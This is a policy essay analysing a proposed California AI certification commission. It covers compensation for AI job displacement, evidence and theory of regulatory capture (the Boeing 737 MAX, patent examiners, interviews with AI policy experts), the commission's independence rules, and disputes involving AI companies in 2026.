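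Counting unfilled jobs is an improvement, but the numbers would still be employers' own estimates. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A regulator could get better answers by asking about facts instead of causes. For example, it could ask how many customer calls people answered last year and how many AI answered. An auditor can check those figures against company records.

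### Should the developer or the employer pay?

Oldham's text cites workers' compensation as a model for making those who cause harm pay for it. But workers' compensation generally charges the employer when a machine injures someone, even if another company built it. The employer decides how to use the machine and knows who got hurt.

Two insurers can buy the same AI system, and one may dismiss 500 clerks while the other keeps its clerks and handles more claims. A charge of $20,000 per displaced worker would cost the first insurer $10 million and the second nothing, so it would directly affect the decision to dismiss people.

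A charge on the developer is less precisely targeted. If Alder passed on its $24 million bill equally to 200,000 business customers, each would pay $120. That includes both insurers, and also a hospital that used AI to write up doctors' notes and dismissed nobody. Alder could charge more to customers who replaced workers, but it would first have to find out which customers had done so.

Charging employers has a serious weakness, though, because they could avoid the charge by not citing AI as the cause of a layoff. New York's employers haven't cited AI even when it costs them nothing, and they would be even less likely to if it meant paying $20,000 a job. A state could avoid this problem by charging for all layoffs, whatever the cause. American unemployment insurance already does this to some extent, since employers whose former workers claim more benefits generally pay higher taxes. But in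 California that tax is at most $434 per employee a year, and a much larger charge could discourage hiring.

AI may also harm employers. If a small translation agency closes because its clients have switched to a chatbot, it has laid off its staff without replacing any of them with AI. Billing the agency would be unfair and probably pointless, since it has no money left. Alder can pay, and there are only a few developers to collect from.

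When an employer has clearly replaced its own workers with AI, it is a better party to charge than the developer. Employers also have better information about job losses, whether or not the cause is clear. Developers are better placed to finance help for other affected workers. A flat levy on their revenue would be the simplest way to do this, because nobody would have to work out who caused which layoff. Oldham's text ruled out such a levy by prohibiting any obligation that wasn't connected to harm from the company's own systems. This rule protects developers from arbitrary demands, but it also makes compensation depend on how much harm each developer's systems caused, which is the hardest number to estimate.

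State lawmakers have mostly looked at charging employers. Mississippi considered a tax of up to $10,000 for each job displaced by AI, and New York considered a similar one, but neither gained much support, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. A New Jersey bill would penalize employers that don't give notice and offer a tax credit of up to $750,000 to those that adopt AI and keep their staff. It would also give displaced workers another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. The credit might be easier to pass than a tax, but it would reward some companies for keeping workers they never planned to dismiss.

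### A best practice for displaced workers

Two candidates for demonstrated best practices on job losses are wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and retraining with a record of what participants earn afterwards. In Hyman's study, workers who received trade assistance earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who didn't, so help of this kind can work.

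No developer appears to have shown such results for people its own systems displaced. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it aimed to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, but the number of certificates doesn't measure whether anyone found a better job. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which tracks how people use its AI across occupations and places. The index is useful for measuring the problem, and other developers could copy it, but it doesn't replace workers' lost income.

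A developer could demonstrate a practice with a fairly simple trial. Alder might invite 2,000 laid-off call-centre workers to apply, choose 1,000 by lottery, and offer them wage insurance and a training course, together costing $20,000 per worker. After two years, Alder would compare the two groups' earnings. The trial would cost about $20 million, less than Alder's bill in the example, and Alder wouldn't need to establish whether AI had caused any particular layoff.

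The results would arrive too late for the Commission's first list. Because a developer needed to meet best practices in every category to be certified, the Commission would probably have had to list something weaker for job losses, such as publishing usage data, to certify anyone in the first year. A developer could then have met the standard on job losses before any displaced worker received help.

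## Evidence of regulatory capture: cases, interviews and career data

If the Commission listed weak practices so that it could certify at least one developer, the companies it regulated would be pleased. That might be a reasonable compromise in the first year, but it would be regulatory capture if developers pressed for a weak list and got one year after year, to the public's detriment.

### How to recognise capture

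The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its classic form in 1971, arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". In his account, established firms want rules that keep newcomers out, and politicians supply them in return for votes and money. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which can protect licence holders from competition.

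Capture can also happen without any such bargain, because regulators rely on firms for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, firms know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. Officials may also come to see problems as the industry does because they spend so much time with it, which scholars call cultural capture.

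Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture too easily. Stigler recommended working out a law's real purpose from who gains by it, but nearly every regulation helps somebody, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss compare this to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him arguing with his father. They want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

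1. Give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railroads. Olney expected that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter proves only that a lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture, although scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened.

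Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Evidence that AI companies had influenced a commission would therefore not be enough to justify abolishing it.

Stigler worried mainly about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss point out that many recent complaints are instead about what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get an agency to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them.

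### Where a list of best practices is exposed

Oldham's scheme could suffer from either kind of capture. Suppose Alder already runs an expensive system for monitoring its AI agents. It could lobby the Commission to list the system as a best practice, which would raise its rivals' costs. The evidence that the system works would be on Alder's servers, and many of the engineers able to check it would work for Alder, Birch or Cedar.

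Corrosive capture would take less effort. All three companies could tell the Commission that monthly shutdown drills aren't feasible for companies of their size. If none of them had tried running such drills, the Commission would have little evidence against this claim.

Oldham's text gives the industry a formal way to reopen the rules. If a majority of covered companies propose methods of reducing harm that differ materially from the Commission's safe harbours, the Commission has 180 days to review and update its regulations. If five companies were covered, three could start a review. A serious AI incident or new evidence of harm could also lead to a review, but workers and the public have no equivalent right to start one.

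The measure has a good defence against corrosive capture through the California Legislature. Lawmakers can amend it by a two-thirds vote to further its purposes, but voters must approve any amendment that reduces its coverage or weakens enforcement. A company therefore could not make such changes by persuading lawmakers alone. The drawback is that a well-intentioned correction might also need voter approval if it narrowed the law.

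Groups other than AI developers would also lobby the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from the many professions that AI threatens, including teachers, lawyers and people in finance and the media. Under Oldham's scheme, a profession could press for a costly standard on job losses in the hope of slowing AI down. Its members might have a fair claim to compensation, but the Commission would have to check their figures as carefully as the developers'.

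### The Boeing 737 MAX

America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft are safe, but it delegates some of the checking to manufacturers under a programme required by Congress, as Good Morning America explains. Boeing employees therefore approve some of Boeing's designs on the government's behalf.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. The aircraft's larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, so a failed sensor could make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia the following March, killing all 346 people on board. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months.

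The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The inspector general identified several reasons:

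- The FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in an existing model. The MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that the agency had first certified in 1967.
- Boeing and the FAA communicated poorly.
- Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing struggled to combine oversight with certification work.
- Boeing's arrangements didn't ensure that the employees who approved designs for the FAA were independent enough.

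The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" that resulted from regulatory capture. According to Airline Weekly, the investigators also concluded that FAA managers had undercut their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on design questions. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month inquiry that collected about 600,000 pages of records.

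The MAX is a clear case of a regulator depending on a company for its knowledge, and a plausible but less certain case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. The public interest is easy to define here, and the FAA plainly failed to protect it. It is harder to show that Boeing caused the failure by influencing the FAA. Some of the evidence is about Boeing withholding information, and a regulator that doesn't know about a flaw hasn't chosen the company's interests over the public's. Congress, not the FAA, had also required the delegation. The managers who overruled their own experts are much better evidence of capture.

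Oldham's scheme would have avoided the FAA's most obvious weakness, because a developer's employees couldn't have certified its plan. It would have been more vulnerable to new technology introduced as a change to an existing product. A developer could have presented an agent with new powers as an update to a familiar model and claimed the exemption for changes that don't materially raise the risk.

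Like Edison's wildfire certificate, the 737 MAX's certification shows that compliance with the rules can be weak evidence of safety. House investigators noted that both Boeing and the FAA had defended the certification as compliant.

Repairing a certification system takes years even after a disaster. According to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the FAA missed the flaws in 2015 and 2016. Congress passed a reform law after the crashes, but in February 2021 the chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) was still urging the FAA to implement it. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the inspector general found that month that the FAA still hadn't set up thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approve designs. The FAA accepted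 all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. The official record lists two still open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft.

### Patent examiners and their next employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides the best large-scale evidence of how often officials favor the firms they regulate, which a single disaster can't show. It covers the US patent office, where examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many examiners leave after a few years to join the law firms that file applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 in a private firm.

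Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about 1.02 million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and to those examiners' later jobs. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 extra patents for every 100 applications.

An innocent explanation is possible, since an examiner might simply admire a firm that files good applications and later choose to work there. Several results count against it:

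- The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical group, so examiners couldn't pick the easy ones.
- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer. These were firms they might have hoped to work for.
- The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners and weaker in recessions.
- Examiners who later left favored firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office didn't.
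- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

All of this can happen without a secret deal, because an examiner who hopes to move to a law firm has reason not to annoy it.

The patent office may not be typical, though, because junior examiners there have a lot of discretion. Their supervisors are busy and mostly approve what they submit. Tabakovic and Wollmann mention studies of bank examiners that found no evidence of capture, and one that found that law firms defending companies against the financial regulator preferred to hire its tougher lawyers. A lawyer may impress a future employer by being good at the job. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that whether such moves are harmful depends on the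 agency.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn against treating their results as a case for banning such moves. A ban could put talented people off joining the agency, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. Their data can't show whether those losses would outweigh the benefit of fairer decisions.

An AI commission's staff would face a stronger version of the same temptation, since leading developers pay their researchers far more than law firms pay former examiners. Any resulting favoritism would also be much harder to detect, because Tabakovic and Wollmann needed a million decisions to measure the effect, and a commission that certified five companies a year would make only 50 in a decade.

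### What people in AI policy have seen

There is no career data yet on AI regulators, so researchers have asked people who watch the industry's lobbying. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Two had worked for Congress, five were academics or researchers, and ten worked for advocacy groups, think tanks or a foundation in the US and Europe. The researchers deliberately invited people with different politics but nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

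In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence AI policy. Agenda-setting means shaping which problems officials think about and which solutions seem normal. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

Companies' voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, can be useful, but some of the experts worried that they can also set the agenda for later laws. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have "to be operating at that level". Alder would gain much the same advantage if the Commission listed its monitoring system.

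Yet most of the experts worried more about weak regulation, or none at all, than about rules that block competition. Only three discussed competition, and two of them doubted that blocked competition was a problem. One, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where a single training run can cost a billion dollars. If the majority is right, the Commission should worry less about Alder getting its own practice listed than about all the developers agreeing that no difficult practice belongs on the list.

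The experts disagreed about whether officials' career moves were already a problem. Several expected the moves to become a problem once there were rules to enforce, because the people who wrote the first rules would be in great demand. One compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when few experts were independent of the industry.

Seventeen interviews can show how influence works but not how common it is. The sample wasn't random, the experts were describing what they had seen or suspected, and people inside the companies might have given a different account. The interviews also predate all American laws on frontier AI. Most of the experts didn't think that companies had captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that they had.

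Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They looked for signs of corporate influence in news articles about major international AI events and identified 27 recurring patterns, some familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The patterns are a useful catalogue of methods, but journalists write about lobbying when it is newsworthy, so the articles can't show how often companies tried these methods and failed. By Carpenter and Moss's test, influence counts as capture only if it has moved policy away from the public interest.

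### The Commission's defences

Oldham seems to have taken capture seriously, since the text devotes several pages to the Commission's independence.

| Safeguard | Terms |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Three commissioners chosen by the governor and confirmed by the Senate, two by the attorney general, one by the Senate Rules Committee and one by the Assembly speaker |
| Tenure | Staggered six-year terms, one reappointment, removal only for cause |
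| Recent industry staff | Barred for three years after a senior job at a covered company, or after earning over $100,000 in a year from such companies |
| Later jobs | For five years, no job at a covered company, no more than $10,000 a year from one, and no representing one before the Commission |
| Funding | A yearly charge of up to 0.5% of a company's California revenue, capped at $20 million |
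| Evaluators | Certified and supervised by the Commission, and independent of developers |

Splitting the appointments is sensible because no single official could choose a majority of the seven, so a company would have to win over at least two of the four appointing authorities. But all four are politicians, and a company with a large budget for campaign donations can give to all of them.

The three-year bar explicitly covers senior staff, but it would also apply to almost any AI researcher at a leading company, because they earn more than $100,000. People who left a company more than three years ago could serve, but for two years they couldn't take part in that company's cases.

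That restriction doesn't suit a scheme that compares developers with one another. Suppose a commissioner used to work for Alder. The commissioner couldn't vote on Alder's certificate, but could perhaps vote to make Birch copy Alder's monitoring system. That vote might be worth more to Alder than a vote on its own certificate. The Commission would have to extend the restriction to any decision that relied on Alder's practices.

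The rules on investments also have a gap. They disqualify anyone with more than $250,000 in a single covered company and admit people with less than $50,000 who disclose the investment and stay out of that company's cases. They don't cover someone with $150,000 who has never worked in the industry.

The five-year bar would stop a commissioner from going directly to a job at Alder, but not to one at Alder's law firm. The patent examiners also went to law firms, and they favored the law firms that filed applications rather than the inventors. A former commissioner at a law firm couldn't represent Alder before the Commission but could advise the colleagues who did. Trade associations and investors could also offer commissioners jobs.

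A more important weakness is that the two bars apply only to commissioners, and the text leaves the Commission to set the rules for staff. The patent study found favoritism among junior employees who made the day-to-day decisions, and the Commission's staff would likewise be the ones judging whether Birch's shutdown drill was good enough. The Commission would have to write strict rules for the same people it was trying to recruit.

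Even for commissioners, the bars would make recruitment harder. A researcher who left a developer, waited three years, served one full term and then waited another five years would spend 14 years away from the leading companies. Few people in mid-career would accept that, so the Commission might attract mostly academics, retired people and lawyers. They could be excellent, but they might depend even more on developers to explain the technology. To compensate, the text lets the Commission pay specialist staff more than normal state salaries. A shorter bar with continued pay might work better, though it would cost more.

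The funding rules are fairly strong, because developers would pay the Commission under a formula and couldn't use these fees to reward lenient decisions. But if three companies each paid the maximum and one moved out of California, the Commission could lose a third of its yearly fees. That risk could influence the Commission even if no company openly threatened to leave. The text also lists gifts among the Commission's sources of money and doesn't forbid gifts from regulated companies. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described a similar problem in Washington, where companies help to pay for some technical jobs in government.

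The rules require evaluators to be independent and forbid conflicts of interest, but they don't specify who would choose and pay each company's evaluator, the factor that mattered most in Gujarat. If the Commission chose and paid the evaluators, they would be far more independent than Boeing's reviewers were.

### How the initiative ended

Oldham's measure drew a dispute about hidden influence before it had enough signatures to reach voters. OpenAI looked into Oldham's background, and it emerged that his stepsister is a senior employee at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. His mother is also a friend of, and a past investor in, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. According to SFist, OpenAI filed a complaint asking the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign watchdog, to investigate Oldham's connections. OpenAI also questioned whether he was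 linked to the anonymous group behind another AI measure filed on the same day.

Oldham denied that anyone had put him up to it. He said that he and his stepsister hadn't been close since his stepfather died 20 years ago, and that her job was "a pure coincidence". He also said that he had met the entrepreneur only a few times, about ten years earlier, and had never heard of the anonymous group. Anthropic said that it had nothing to do with the measures and opposed them, and that the complaint seemed to be a personal attack on one of its employees.

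Oldham told Politico that he withdrew the measures because of "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". SFist's account doesn't specify what the threats were. A complaint to a regulator can feel like a threat to someone with no lawyer, but it's also a normal way to find out who is behind a ballot measure, which voters have good reason to want to know.

If OpenAI's suspicion is correct, a rival's associates were trying to write rules that OpenAI would have to follow, much as Stigler's theory predicts. If Oldham's account is correct, a powerful company frightened a private citizen out of proposing a law. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. A family connection is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic was involved.

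The dispute probably didn't change the law. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that of the 2,152 initiatives Californians had submitted by late 2025, only 19% reached the ballot and 35% of those passed, or about one in 15 overall. Oldham also had no campaign. OpenAI knew the process well because it had proposed its own initiative on companion chatbot safety. The dispute may have a more lasting effect on other people without lawyers, who now have a reason to hesitate before proposing rules for AI companies.

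### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A regulator that relies on developers for information also needs their employees to be willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

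The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

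Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets. But even if the company was justified, an engineer elsewhere who isn't sure what they're allowed to share may now tell an evaluator less.

Oldham's text would have helped in some cases. It forbids retaliation against people who report violations or take part in enforcement, and a fired employee could be reinstated with back pay. An engineer who answered questions from a Commission-certified evaluator would probably have been covered, but one who volunteered a concern to an evaluator invited by the company might not have been, especially if the concern wasn't about a violation.

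A clearer rule would let employees tell an official evaluator anything relevant to safety and put the duty of secrecy on the evaluator. The text already puts this duty on Commission staff and contractors, who could be jailed for up to a year for leaking confidential information.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

Companies also need to be able to talk to one another to copy each other's safeguards. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

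The subscribers' concern has some basis. If competitors agree to release better products more slowly, customers lose, and companies can easily describe such an agreement as a safety measure. Companies do sometimes agree not to compete, as German carmakers did on diesel exhaust. But antitrust law forbids such agreements, and several executives can each publicly call for a slowdown without having agreed to anything. They may also sincerely believe the technology is dangerous.

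Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems better, because an exemption broad enough to be useful could also protect a cartel.

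Oldham's scheme would have reduced the need for such talks, because Birch could have copied Alder's published practices without speaking to Alder. Federal antitrust law also generally lets a state restrict competition through its own regulation. But in a 2015 case about a North Carolina dental board run largely by practising dentists, the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates gets this exemption only if the state supervises it. Oldham's independence rules would have kept current industry staff off the Commission, which would have helped protect its decisions from an antitrust challenge.

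The lawsuit could still make companies more cautious about what they write in a public plan. A developer's lawyers might worry that a promise to hold back a model until rivals had adopted the same safeguard could look like an offer to slow down together. A promise to hold the model back until it passed a particular test would be legally safer and more useful to the public.

### Would certification entrench the largest companies?

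Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects big companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Certification by comparison could make this worse, because the richest company can develop the most expensive safeguards, which could then become the standard. The cap on fees also favors larger companies. A company would pay at most $20 million, which is 0.5% of California revenue for a company with $4 billion but only 0.1% for one with $20 billion.

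The usual reply is that small companies are exempt, because a company must meet at least two of the text's six size measures:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- more than 10²⁶ operations used to train a model
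- more than 500 employees working on AI

This is a good answer for most university laboratories and for a start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model, but it's less convincing for a young company that wants to challenge the leaders. A new developer with 120 employees that raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion would meet two of the measures before selling anything, and the law would cover it as soon as it had built a frontier model in California.

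The company could bear the fees, but a delay would hurt it much more. If it spends $60 million a month and has only one product, a 180-day delay order would cost it about $360 million, or 30% of the money it had raised. A large rival would keep earning from its older models during a delay. The newcomer's best protection is the undefined phrase "comparable scale", because it limits the practices the Commission could hold the newcomer to.

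There is little evidence that large AI companies want rules that keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposes a central regulator, yet it concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such rules. Wei and colleagues' interviews are consistent with this. Companies' behavior could change once a certificate became valuable, because they might defend a barrier they had never asked for.

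A longer grace period would help challengers more than higher size thresholds would. A newly covered company with a year to match its rivals' practices could build safeguards suited to its own systems, but it would also be under looser supervision while its models were improving fastest. The Commission could limit that risk by applying the grace period only to the rules on job losses and concentration of power, and requiring basic safeguards against cyberattacks and loss of control from the start.
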